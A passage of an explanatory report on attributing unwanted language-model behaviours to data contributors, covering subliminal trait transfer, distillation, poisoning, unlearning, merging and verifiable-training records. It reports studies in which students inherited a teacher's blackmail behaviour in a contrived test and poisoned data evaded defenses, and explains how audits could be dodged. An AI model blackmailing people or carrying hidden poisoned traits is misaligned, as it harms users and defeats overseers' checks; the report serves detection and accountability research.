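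*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities can recover the trait from hundreds of examples, but one trained only on the tokens the teacher wrote needs far more. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on number lists came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's favorite animal or color. The average shift was 0.81% with 10,000 lists and 5.44% with 100,000. So a contributor who supplies little model-written data is less likely to pass on a trait this way, and it is harder to test whether they did.

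### Deleting the bad answers, or replacing them

Traits can also pass between models that do not share a starting point. Developers often train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation, and the student model can inherit habits as well as skills. In June 2026, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind published experiments on three habits of the company's Gemini models. The models expressed distress when a user kept telling them they were wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

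The researchers trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, using 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 instruction data. They used the same prompts each time, but took the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, from two other companies' models, or from the original Olmo dataset. The model trained on Gemini's answers doubted the date and committed blackmail. Both behaviors largely disappeared with the other answers, so they came from Gemini's answers. The distress depended more on the prompts than on the source of the answers.

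Next, the researchers looked for the answers responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date and 540 had one that involved role play. When they replaced Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's, the doubts about the date disappeared, and doing the same for the role-play prompts eliminated the blackmail. But deleting those prompts and their answers had almost no effect.

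If hospital 3 had supplied the role-play answers, its leave-one-out effect on blackmail would be about zero, yet replacing its answers with better ones would have prevented the behavior. The two results differ because the effect of removing data depends on what takes its place.

The researchers also ran the experiment the other way, using Gemini's answers on the date or role-play prompts and Olmo's on all the rest, and each habit appeared. This shows that the original answers were sufficient to produce the habits, so it is much better evidence against them than the repair alone. The repair might have worked only because the replacement answers taught the opposite habit.

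At least for blackmail, though, many other small sets of Gemini's answers were also enough to increase the behavior, including the answers to 89 safety-related prompts, which made up less than 1% of the data. The researchers point out that attribution methods based on removing a few examples are poorly suited to a trait with many sufficient sources.

It is less clear why deletion fails. The teacher and student had different starting parameters, which counts against subliminal learning in the strict sense. The remaining answers may have contained versions of the trait too mild for an automated grader to notice. Or the student may have inferred from thousands of ordinary answers what kind of assistant would write them, and adopted that assistant's other habits too. The researchers say they still do not know which features of the data carry the traits. Lee, Rosser and colleagues, whose filtering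 results on Olmo 3 were similarly disappointing, also suspected that the cause was spread across the data.

A contributor who used a censored teacher did not necessarily pass the censorship on. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models for financial reasoning on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. This Chinese model scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. The students got better at finance and were no more censored than the American model they started from. However, training on a narrow subject may be unlikely to transfer censorship, and the study comes from CTGT, a company that released one of its own finance models alongside it.

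All these traits arose by accident in ordinary training or were created by researchers studying a mechanism. Filters do no better against an adversary. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 data-level defenses, and deliberately poisoned data survived all of them.

### Naming the hidden trait from gradients

Comparing gradients may help when reading the data is not enough. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tested this idea on the *Phantom Transfer* datasets. The goal was to identify a hidden trait without knowing it in advance, then find the examples that carried it.

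Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, reports that the teacher had a hidden bias in favor of one of four subjects: Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Each of the teacher's 4,000 responses was paired with an answer to the same prompt that lacked the bias. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, served as both teacher and student.

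Their method for naming the trait, GradDiff, compares the gradients from the poisoned responses with those from the clean ones and lists the model's labeled features that differ most. For the four datasets, the labels concerned US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. A person could guess the trait's subject from any of these. ActDiff, which makes the same comparison with activations, gave labels less obviously connected to the trait. This fits the earlier finding that the signal is hard to see in activations.

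These labels identify a topic but not the model's attitude toward it. The label "Soviet history", for example, does not show whether the finished model will praise or condemn Stalin. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, a student's image representations moved toward an animal or color by a similar amount whether its teacher loved, hated or merely thought about that animal or color. Students of the teacher that hated owls never named the owl as their favorite, while students of the one that loved owls did so 9% of the time. An investigator would still have to question the finished model to learn its attitude toward the topic.

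To find the responsible examples, Rosser and colleagues used methods that already know the trait. They replaced 1% of the poisoned responses, about 40 of the 4,000, with their clean twins, retrained the model, and measured how often it mentioned the hidden subject:

| How the 1% was chosen | Mention rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model reading the responses | 54% |
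| By MAGIC | 37% |
| By SwapMagic | 31% |

MAGIC, described earlier, computes exact derivatives through the whole training run, and SwapMagic is a new variant from Rosser and colleagues. Changing 40 answers halved the behavior, which is remarkable for data that look harmless. The language model's poor performance is just as informative, since it had been told what to look for and was given the same responses. With larger replacements, some of the improvement came from adding clean data, because replacing random responses also helped.

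However, GradDiff needs a clean version of each response, which a researcher who built the teacher can produce by running it again without the hidden instruction. Hospital 3 has only one version of its records, and may not know which model wrote them or what instructions it had. Finding the examples also requires a known trait to measure, and MAGIC requires a training run that the investigator can repeat exactly. Using one model as both teacher and student probably makes the signal as clear as it can be.

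Barlark reports that Rosser and colleagues call the task unrealistically favorable and that their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. Rosser's group also found the methods slow and expensive. *Non-Semantic Distillation* also acknowledges that its success with gradients depended on having the right vectors to compare them with. Without those vectors, the researchers would probably not have recognized the signal.

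GradDiff's list always has something at the top, just as a ranking of contributors does. Before accusing anyone, an investigator should run GradDiff on pairs of clean datasets to see how suspicious the labels look when there is nothing to find.

### When the origin is outside the consortium

Searching an accused contributor's data cannot clear the contributor, because the data can cause a behavior without containing anything a reader would recognize as bad.

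Examining one contributor's data in isolation can also miss the problem. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found examples that did little in one training set but created a hidden behavior in another, because of the clean data around them. Hospital 3 could train a model on its own records, test it thoroughly and find no problem, yet those records could still help cause the behavior when combined with the other hospitals' records.

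A contributor can pass on a behavior through harmless-looking data without knowing it. If hospital 3 used a commercial model to summarize patient notes, checking every summary against the original would catch medical errors but not a habit inherited from the model. Analyzing gradients can't determine what the hospital should have done about that risk, which is a question of fault.

The trait may then have originated with the company that made the summarizing model. That company never joined the consortium and may not know it exists. Such chains are already common in language model training. Ai2 built the Olmo instruction data that Google DeepMind used, but two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote its answers.

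An upstream model used by several contributors can also make each of them look harmless. Suppose hospitals 1, 2 and 3 all used the same model to summarize their notes, and any two sets of summaries are enough to make the jointly trained model refuse too often. Each hospital then has a leave-one-out effect of 0, like the three contributors with 150 bad documents each. It is clearer to treat the summarizing model as the contributor. If replacing all three hospitals' summaries with ones from a different model stopped the excess refusals, they could be attributed to the original summarizing model.

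A coordinator that can read individual updates might look for this common influence directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) analyzes how to find an unknown trait by combining several updates. Suppose three updates are (3, 1), (−2, 1) and (−1, 1), where the first number reflects each hospital's specialty and the second an inherited trait. Averaging them gives (0, 1), which cancels out the specialties and leaves the trait.

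The method assumes that the trait appears in every update with the same sign, more consistently than any skill, and that the tasks do not require it. The first assumption seems more worrying than the second. If three hospitals all train the model on medical summaries, they all teach it to summarize, and that skill would survive the averaging too.

A student's habit may not exactly match its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can become more likely to express traits related to its teacher's, as well as the same trait. For example, a teacher whose favorite color is emerald might produce a student that favors another color. An investigator who ruled out every upstream model that lacked the student's exact habit could therefore rule out the source.

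An upstream model can pass on a behavior without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, while a second model, the judge, scored each one. The judge's hidden preference still reached the student through the scores alone. They detected no transfer from judges that had acquired the same preference from other data or were built on a different model. A consortium that recorded only who wrote each training text would miss this source, just as a ranking of the models that wrote Olmo's preference data left out the model that graded that data.

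There may not even be a second model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favorite animals by choosing which truly random numbers to train on. The numbers that worked varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The numbers had no author and no hidden message, so only whoever selected them was responsible for the change. In joint training, that could be the coordinator.

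## Can removing a suspect's contribution confirm the finding?

The coordinator can test an attribution score by building a model without the contributor and measuring the behavior again. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) consider retraining from scratch without the data the most convincing way to remove its influence, because the new model is not trained on that data.

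### Retraining, with a control

A full retraining run takes a lot of compute. The 7-billion-parameter public model used in *FlexOlmo* took three days to train on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 37,000 chip-hours. One run is rarely enough, because results vary with the random seed. In the earlier example of flattery scores, five runs with the contributor and five without would be enough to detect a drop of 0.05, but not one of 0.01. Joint training often starts from a finished model, so each run takes much less compute. In federated learning, though, all the other contributors would have to take part again, including any that have since left.

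The test also needs a control, because removing any contributor leaves less data and gives the others more weight, which can change a behavior that has no special connection to the removed party. The coordinator should therefore train another version without an unsuspected contributor of similar size. The flattery score might be 0.31 with everyone, 0.21 without hospital 3, and 0.28 without hospital 2, the control. Removing hospital 3 then lowers the score by 0.10 and removing hospital 2 lowers it by 0.03, so only the remaining 0.07 is evidence against hospital 3. With five seeds for each of the three versions, this takes 15 runs.

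Running more seeds cannot make up for having few contributors to compare. Honest hospitals also differ from one another, so even if nothing set hospital 3 apart from the other four, removing it would have the largest effect one time in five. The size of the gap between its effect and the others' therefore matters more than its rank.

It also helps to compare the models at several points in training. Luo and colleagues did this in their deletion experiments to avoid mistaking a temporary difference for a lasting effect.

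If the behavior disappears only when the suspect's contribution is removed, that is good evidence that the contribution caused it, but not that the suspect is at fault. If the behavior remains, the suspect may still share responsibility, because another contributor's data may have been enough to produce it.

### Subtracting a contribution

Some models allow removal without retraining. In model merging, several parties separately train copies of one starting model, and the coordinator combines the results. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) writes a merged model as the starting model plus a combined change. With simple averaging, this is

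merged model = starting model + p_1 × change_1 + p_2 × change_2 + … + p_n × change_n

where change_i is the difference between contributor i's finished model and the starting model, and p_i is its weight. No contributor trained on top of another's work, so dropping one term gives exactly the model that the others would have produced at the same weights. Some merging methods are not plain sums. TIES, for example, discards small changes, and when contributors push a parameter in opposite directions, it keeps only the stronger direction. The coordinator then has to repeat the merge without the suspect, but this still requires no training.

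Merging is convenient but loses some performance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier results for image classifiers, in which merged pairs kept 98.9% of their specialized performance and a merge of eight kept 91.2%. A single model trained on all eight tasks kept 99.4%.

The subtraction is exact for the parameters, but its effect on behavior depends on the other parts. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) tested forecasts of how one model's changes interfere with another model. Forecasts computed at the model receiving the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the real effect, compared with 0.12 for forecasts computed at the original starting model. An investigator should therefore compare the merged model with and without the suspect's part, not just add that part to the starting model.

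Federated averaging also adds up weighted changes, but subtracting a suspect's saved updates doesn't remove all of the suspect's influence, because after the first round every contributor computes its update on a model that the suspect has already changed. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls this forward coupling.

Suppose contributors A and B have equal weights and train a one-parameter model that starts at 0. A's data fit best at 14 and B's at 2, and each update covers half the distance from the current value to the contributor's best value. In round 1, A sends +7 and B sends +1, so the average moves the parameter to 4. In round 2, A sends +5 and B sends −1, because the parameter is now too high for B's data. The average moves the parameter to 6, where it ends.

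Without A, B would have sent +1 and then +0.5, and the parameter would have ended at 1.5. Replaying B's saved updates of +1 and −1 instead brings it back to 0. B's second saved update corrected for A's influence, so B would not have sent it if A had been absent. An investigator relying on the replay would conclude that A raised the parameter by 6 rather than 4.5.

### Correcting the saved updates

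FedEraser, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the size of each saved update but gets its direction by briefly training the rebuilt model. In the example, B's second update had a size of 1. The rebuilt model's parameter is 1 after the first round, and training on B's data from there would raise it, so FedEraser adds 1 and the parameter ends at 2.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, estimate how much each update would have differed if the contributor had started from the rebuilt model:

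estimated update = saved update + rate × (rebuilt model − original model)

The rate is the change in the update for each unit the parameter rises, which is −0.5 for B. In round 2, the parameter is 1 in the rebuilt model and was 4 in the original, so the estimate is −1 + (−0.5) × (1 − 4) = +0.5, which is correct. In a real network, the coordinator has to approximate the rate from earlier rounds, so errors build up.

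| Method | B's first update | B's second update | Final parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without A | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Replaying saved updates | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| FedEraser | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| FedRecover, with the exact rate | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

In experiments, both methods did much better than plain replay. Liu and colleagues removed one of 20 contributors from a classifier of small color photos. Plain replay reached 40.8% accuracy, while FedEraser reached 56.2%, about half a point below retraining. Over four datasets, FedEraser came within 0.61 points of retraining on average and took about a quarter of the time retraining took. Attempts to detect whether the removed contributor's records were in the training data worked about as well on FedEraser's models as on retrained ones.

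Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on a backdoor that 40 of 100 contributors had planted in a model for recognizing handwritten digits. The backdoor worked every time in the original model, but in only 1% of tests after either FedRecover or full retraining. FedRecover saved the remaining contributors 88% of the work, though they still had to compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. In the same series of experiments, replay with no new training produced models little better than random guessing.

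A successful repair is evidence against the removed group as a whole, but not against each member. Cao and colleagues removed all 40 attackers at once. In other tests, they also removed some honest contributors by mistake, and the rebuilt models were still about as accurate as retrained ones.

The proof that FedRecover stays close to retraining also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. A control is as necessary here as in full retraining, because removing an innocent contributor also introduces approximation errors. Neither method can be used unless the coordinator saved the individual updates.

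### When a behavior is only suppressed

Approximate unlearning edits the finished model instead of rebuilding it. *Federated Unlearning* (2022) describes a method in which the departing contributor trains the model to do badly on that contributor's data, while keeping it within a set distance of a reference model built from the others' models. The remaining contributors then train for a few more rounds. In a dispute, this method would rely on the suspect to carry out a crucial step.

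*DRAGD* (2025) describes an alternative that subtracts a contributor's saved updates from the model, then repairs the damage through distillation. If the original model is the teacher, it could pass the unwanted behavior back to the repaired model.

A behavior may vanish after such an edit even if it came from another contributor. Suppose hospital 3's records contain ordinary, justified refusals, and another hospital planted the refusals to discuss migraine. Training the model to do badly on hospital 3's records would discourage refusals in general, so the planted ones might stop too.

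The behavior may also remain in a hidden form after unlearning. Suppose a model refuses whenever a − b is at least 3, and one contributor's data raised a from 0 to 5 while b stayed at 0. Retraining without that contributor would leave both at 0. Unlearning might instead raise b to 3, which reduces the difference to 2 and stops the refusals. If later training on unrelated data lowers b by 1 in both models, the edited model starts refusing again because its difference is back to 3, while the retrained model's difference is only 1. Training the edited model a little further on harmless data is a simple check for this problem.

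### Keeping contributions separate from the start

Removal is much easier if the parties plan for it. SISA, the method of Bourtoule and colleagues, divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by majority vote. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. The coordinator also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a copy before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the record was added.

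With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photos of house numbers. It lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photos, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points.

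If every contributor had its own shard, the coordinator could remove a contributor by ignoring its model's vote. But each hospital's model would then learn only from that hospital's patients. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes a related design with no coordinator, in which each party keeps small distilled copies of its neighbors' models and deletes a copy when that neighbor leaves.

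In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains its own expert module alongside a frozen copy of the public model. A router chooses which modules process each token, and each owner also trains the router entry for its module. No owner's training depends on another's, so deleting a module and its router entry gives the model that the remaining owners would have built. When the researchers deleted the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its other abilities barely changed. They did not test whether deleting a module would eliminate an unwanted behavior.

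One optional step makes removal less exact. After combining the modules, the coordinator can tune all the router entries together on public text that resembles the owners' data. Each entry then depends on which other modules were present. Skipping this step lowered the average benchmark score from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a small loss for exact removal. The coordinator could also repeat the tuning without the suspect's module.

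Separate modules let the coordinator test every group of contributors. Seven contributors can form 128 groups, counting the empty one, and the coordinator could measure a behavior with each group's modules without training anything. This would give exact Shapley values and show which modules matter only in combination.

Combinations seem to matter. On nine multiple-choice tests, the public model averaged 68.7 and every owner's model scored lower by itself, but the full combination scored 70.8. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) note in *FlexMoRE* that the solo tests left out the public model, which the modules had learned to work with, so the solo scores are probably too low.

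Keeping the modules separate lowers quality. In a smaller version with four data sources, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained on the pooled data with no restrictions scored 51.5 using about twice as much computation. When the pooled model was limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore to half the data, it scored 46.3.

Pirchert and colleagues shrank the model by replacing most modules with compact approximations. Their best version had less than a third of the parameters and averaged 47.18, compared with 45.46 for full-size modules. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), this work is part of Danish Foundation Models, a project meant to let hospitals and public bodies contribute to language models without sharing their data.

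Separation is harder to maintain in post-training, the later stages that shape how a model follows instructions and refuses requests. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that FlexOlmo's approach of freezing all the shared layers no longer worked. A module for using software tools scored 20.3 with those layers frozen, but 46.4 when its training could change the layers that handle the model's input and output tokens. Their method, BAR, therefore lets contributors change some shared layers and then averages the results. BAR scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for full retraining.

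Switching off a contributor's module in BAR leaves that contributor's changes in the averaged layers. The coordinator can remove the whole contribution by averaging those layers again without the contributor and retraining the router, but only if it kept each contributor's version of the layers.

A module can also have effects that its label doesn't suggest. BAR's starting model scored 51.3 on safety tests. Adding the math module raised this to 69.5, the code and tool modules raised it to 74.9, and the safety module raised it to 94.0. More than half of the improvement came before the safety module was added, probably because the researchers had mixed general instruction data into every module's training. Without that data, an early version of the math module scored 43.2 on safety instead of 72.7.

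Ordinary mixture-of-experts models lack this kind of separation. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts, by switching experts off. Most of the experts' apparent specialization disappeared under this test.

### Unwanted behavior in merged models

Even exact removal can give misleading results. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice or risky financial advice. The fine-tuning also made these models give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Merging a medical model with a financial one preserved 83% to 96% of this broader misbehavior at every mix tested. An equal mix of the medical model and a harmless one preserved about 1%.

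The result of removing a suspect's contribution depends on what replaces it, as with deleted training data. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the financial part of an equal merge of the two bad models caused the broader misbehavior. Dropping that part and giving the medical part full weight leaves the misbehavior in place, which seems to clear the financial part, but replacing it with a harmless part nearly eliminates the misbehavior, which seems to implicate it.

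Merging with a harmless model reduced the broader misbehavior, a side effect of training, more than the narrow behavior the models were trained on. In a merge that was 60% medical model and 40% harmless model, 10% of the broader misbehavior remained, but 37% of the bad medical advice did. A merged model could therefore pass a general safety test and still give patients dangerous answers.

Merging also fails to reproduce some results of joint training. Zhou and Rodolà examined a model trained jointly on two tasks to answer questions about another model's activations. In 23.7% of tests, it uncovered a secret word that the other model was hiding. Models trained on only one of the tasks did so in at most 9.5% of tests, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. An investigator who merged separately trained parts to save the compute of joint retraining could miss a behavior that comes only from training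 on the data together.

Merging models that seem safe individually can also produce a harmful one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports harmful response rates rising from 1.9% to as much as 85.4% after such merges.

The merging method can also determine which contributor's behavior remains. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged a model trained to rate the harmfulness of medical requests with one trained to refuse harmful requests. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of attacks, but their accuracy at rating harm fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%. Training on refusals had changed the parameters four to five times as much as training on ratings.

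Choudhary and colleagues then trained the refusal model on as few examples as the rating model and merged the two again. The merged model refused 69.2% of attacks with TIES but only 29.2% with DARE-TIES, a variant that randomly drops some of the changes before merging. Both merges used the same two models, so the difference came from the coordinator's choice of method, and removing either contributor would not have revealed that.

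## What records would let distrustful parties check the finding?

The coordinator usually saves the updates used as evidence, runs the tracing method and reports the result, even though it had more control over the model than any contributor did. If it swapped the saved updates of hospitals 2 and 3 before running FLForensics, the method would trace the behavior to the wrong hospital, and neither hospital could prove the swap.

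The coordinator may also have caused the behavior. Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* that it can bias a model, ignore some contributors or insert a backdoor. It can also affect the model's behavior without changing any updates. In a simulation by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *DIST-FL*, a coordinator kept leaving out 25 contributors who had photos of trucks, and the finished model recognized trucks poorly.

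With pooled data, the coordinator also chooses the order of the examples. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that the order alone can change what a model learns, even if every example is clean. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway to the next example. It ends at 2 if the examples are 0 and then 4, but at 1 if they are 4 and then 0.

Useful records have to bind the coordinator as well as the contributors, and the parties have to make them before anyone knows what the dispute will be about.

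### Commitments, signatures and a shared log

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. If hospital 3 publishes the fingerprint of its training records before the first round, it cannot later give investigators a cleaned-up version without being detected. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The hospital should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short record and check the guess against the fingerprint.

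If the hospital hashed the whole dataset at once, it would have to reveal every record to prove that one was included. A Merkle tree avoids this. The hospital hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs until one is left, and publishes that one. To prove that a record was included, it reveals the record and one neighboring fingerprint from each level. For a million records, the proof needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

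Each contributor also signs its updates with a private key. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) requires the signature to cover the training session and round number too, so that nobody can reuse an old update in a later round. Including the fingerprint of the shared model that the contributor started from would also help, because an update makes sense only relative to that model.

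The coordinator should sign the models it sends out, the weights, the list of participants and the order of any pooled data. The parties can also prevent the coordinator from choosing that order. Each party commits to a random number, they all reveal their numbers, and the total becomes the seed that determines the order. Nobody can control the total if at least one party chose at random. Refusing to reveal a number has to count as a fault, because otherwise the last party to reveal could block a total it disliked.

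All these records go into an append-only log, in which every entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry would change all the later fingerprints. VeilFL's public log of rule violations is an example of such a log. A coordinator that runs the log alone could still show different versions to different hospitals, so the hospitals should compare the latest fingerprint with each other.

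| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to a dataset | The contributor had fixed these records by a certain time | Whether it trained on them, or on others as well |
| Signed update | The holder of a key sent this update in this round | How the sender produced it |
| Log of weights, participants and data order | What the coordinator announced, and when | Whether it did what it announced |
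| Saved models and updates | Whether the coordinator combined the updates as announced | What happened on the contributors' machines |
| Replay from committed data | This data and this procedure produce this update | Whether the data are harmless |

### Who stores the evidence

Fingerprints take up almost no space, but they are useless in an investigation unless someone has kept the files they were made from. At 2 bytes per parameter, an update to a 7-billion-parameter model is 14 GB. With 20 contributors and 500 rounds, the 10,000 updates take 140 TB, and storing the shared model from each round takes another 7 TB. The fingerprints of all the updates fit in 320 KB.

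Many projects train only small add-on matrices, called adapters. If each adapter update is 40 MB, all 10,000 take 400 GB and fit on one ordinary disk, so these projects have little reason not to keep them all.

Contributors could also store their own updates, at 7 TB each for the full model or 20 GB for adapters, while the log keeps only the fingerprints. This suits hospitals that do not want the coordinator to read their updates unless there is a dispute. A guilty contributor might then claim to have lost its files, so the parties should agree in advance on how to treat a missing file.

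### Checking the coordinator's arithmetic

Anyone who has the updates and weights can check the coordinator by redoing the aggregation. Checking is harder when contributors want to hide their updates from one another. In that case, Lesaignoux and colleagues use Pedersen commitments, which can be added together without being opened.

In a toy version, a contributor commits to a number m by choosing a random number r and publishing the remainder of 2ᵐ × 3ʳ after division by 23. Contributor A commits to 2 with r = 1, which gives 12. Contributor B commits to 3 with r = 4, which gives 4. The product of the two commitments is 48, which leaves a remainder of 2. If the coordinator announces that the committed numbers sum to 5 and the random numbers also sum to 5, anyone can check that 2⁵ × 3⁵ leaves the same remainder. The check reveals neither A's number nor B's. Real systems use groups so large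 that nobody can find a false sum that passes.

In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, contributors publish such commitments on an append-only board. The coordinator, which sees the updates themselves, compares each one with the sum of all of them, drops those that point in too different a direction, and averages the rest. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it applied the announced rule to every validly signed update. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret numbers behind it. If the coordinator omitted, replaced or invented an update, its proof would fail.

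The rule had to be simple enough to prove, which made it slightly less effective. Under attack, accuracy averaged 2.7 percentage points below that of ordinary training with no attack. The same group's earlier method, which is impractical to prove, averaged 1.8 points below. At the scales tested, the proofs took minutes to make and check, and occupied hundreds of megabytes.

However, the protocol needs one commitment per parameter, and each takes about 29 bytes on the elliptic curve used in the tests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the commitments would take up 203 GB per update and about 2,000 TB for the whole run. For the adapters, they would take up 5.8 TB. The protocol also hides which updates the coordinator dropped, so that attackers cannot learn to stay just inside the limit. An investigator would have to get that information from the coordinator to rule out the dropped updates,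 which cannot have caused the behavior because they never entered the model.

The method of Bottoni and colleagues works under secure aggregation and scales to models with millions of parameters. Each contributor sends a masked update and a signature, and the signatures combine into a valid signature on the sum of the updates. Any contributor can check that the sum is correct for the listed participants, but the check does not show what any one of them sent.

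*FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) lets a contributor prove that it helped train a model without revealing its identity. The proof takes 0.06 seconds, and the system adds about a second to each round. It is designed for contributors who want to claim ownership. A contributor who expects blame would have no reason to come forward, so a dispute needs signed participant lists instead. *FedPoP* also assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol.

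### Replaying the training

Even if the updates are summed correctly, a contributor may have made one up. A party can check an update directly by replaying the training from the logged model on the committed data and seeing whether the same update comes out.

The same training step can give different results on different hardware, because graphics chips add numbers in different orders and rounding can make the order matter. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in 16-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, and then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504, and then adding 65,504 gives 0. These differences build up over a run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that repeated runs were identical on one chip architecture, but that different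 architectures produced "fundamentally different models".

That paper's remedy is to round intermediate results so coarsely that the differences disappear, but Badash and colleagues object that storing the rounding decisions takes a lot of space. They instead worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips add up products, and built a simulator that reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' bit for bit in every test, including on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The investigator only needs to know which chip the contributor used. Matrix multiplication is the hardest part of training to reproduce, but the other operations need a fixed order too.

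Exact replay also makes disputes much easier to settle. Suppose two parties run the same million training steps, log a fingerprint after each one, and end with different models. They compare fingerprints at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. After about 20 comparisons they find the first step where they disagree, and a referee needs to rerun only that step. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this kind of checking works as long as one of the parties running the computation is honest.

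In federated learning, however, replay would expose the contributors' private data. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore replays steps inside secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute on data split into random-looking parts. Because this is slow, it checks only a random sample of steps, chosen after the contributors have committed to their data and updates. For a small image classifier with five contributors and 1,000 rounds, the paper estimates that replaying every step would take 32 minutes and replaying 1% would take under 20 seconds.

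Auditing a random sample of rounds is more likely to catch a long deception than a short one. Most backdoors in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues needed about 36 rounds. A contributor that fakes its update in 36 rounds has a 30% chance of being caught if each round has a 1% chance of an audit, and a 98% chance if each round has a 10% chance. A contributor that needs only one round will probably escape at either rate.

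The private replay does not match the original exactly, so Su and colleagues measured how much honest results differ and rejected anything beyond that. They rejected 32% of honest updates on longer texts when they based the limits on only 20 honest steps, but none when they used 100. They also tried attacks designed to stay within the limits. None succeeded in 200 attempts per model at each strength, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. The largest model had 0.6 billion parameters, and they trained only adapters in its last two layers.

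### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Two older proposals use replay without private computation. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) lets a trainer prove that it did the work of training a model. The trainer saves the parameters at regular intervals and logs which examples it used in between. According to *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the verifier sorts the intervals by how far the parameters moved, replays those with the largest movements, and rejects the record if the result is too far from the saved parameters.

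Both the tolerance and the selection make cheating possible. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) distinguishes false records containing a step that honest training could not produce from those that would pass as valid but take less computation than real training. The check also focuses on large changes to the model, so it could miss a backdoor introduced through small ones.

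Proof-of-training-data comes closer to tracing, because it tests whether the trainer used the data it claims and nothing else. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the verifier gets the saved models and the claimed order of the data. It replays a few suspicious segments of training and runs checks that need less computation on every segment. One of these checks uses the tendency of a model to have unusually low loss on examples it has just seen. If the claimed examples show no such dip, the trainer probably used something else.

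Replaying random segments of a training record is better at catching large lies than small ones. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a backdoor, and those could all be in one segment. A verifier that replays 20 of 1,000 segments at random has a 2% chance of choosing that segment.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step without revealing the data or the model. Checking such a proof takes far less work than repeating the computation, because the verifier can test a long calculation at random points. Suppose a trainer claims that multiplying two matrices, A and B, gives C:

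A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (2 0; 1 2), claimed C = (4 4; 10 9)

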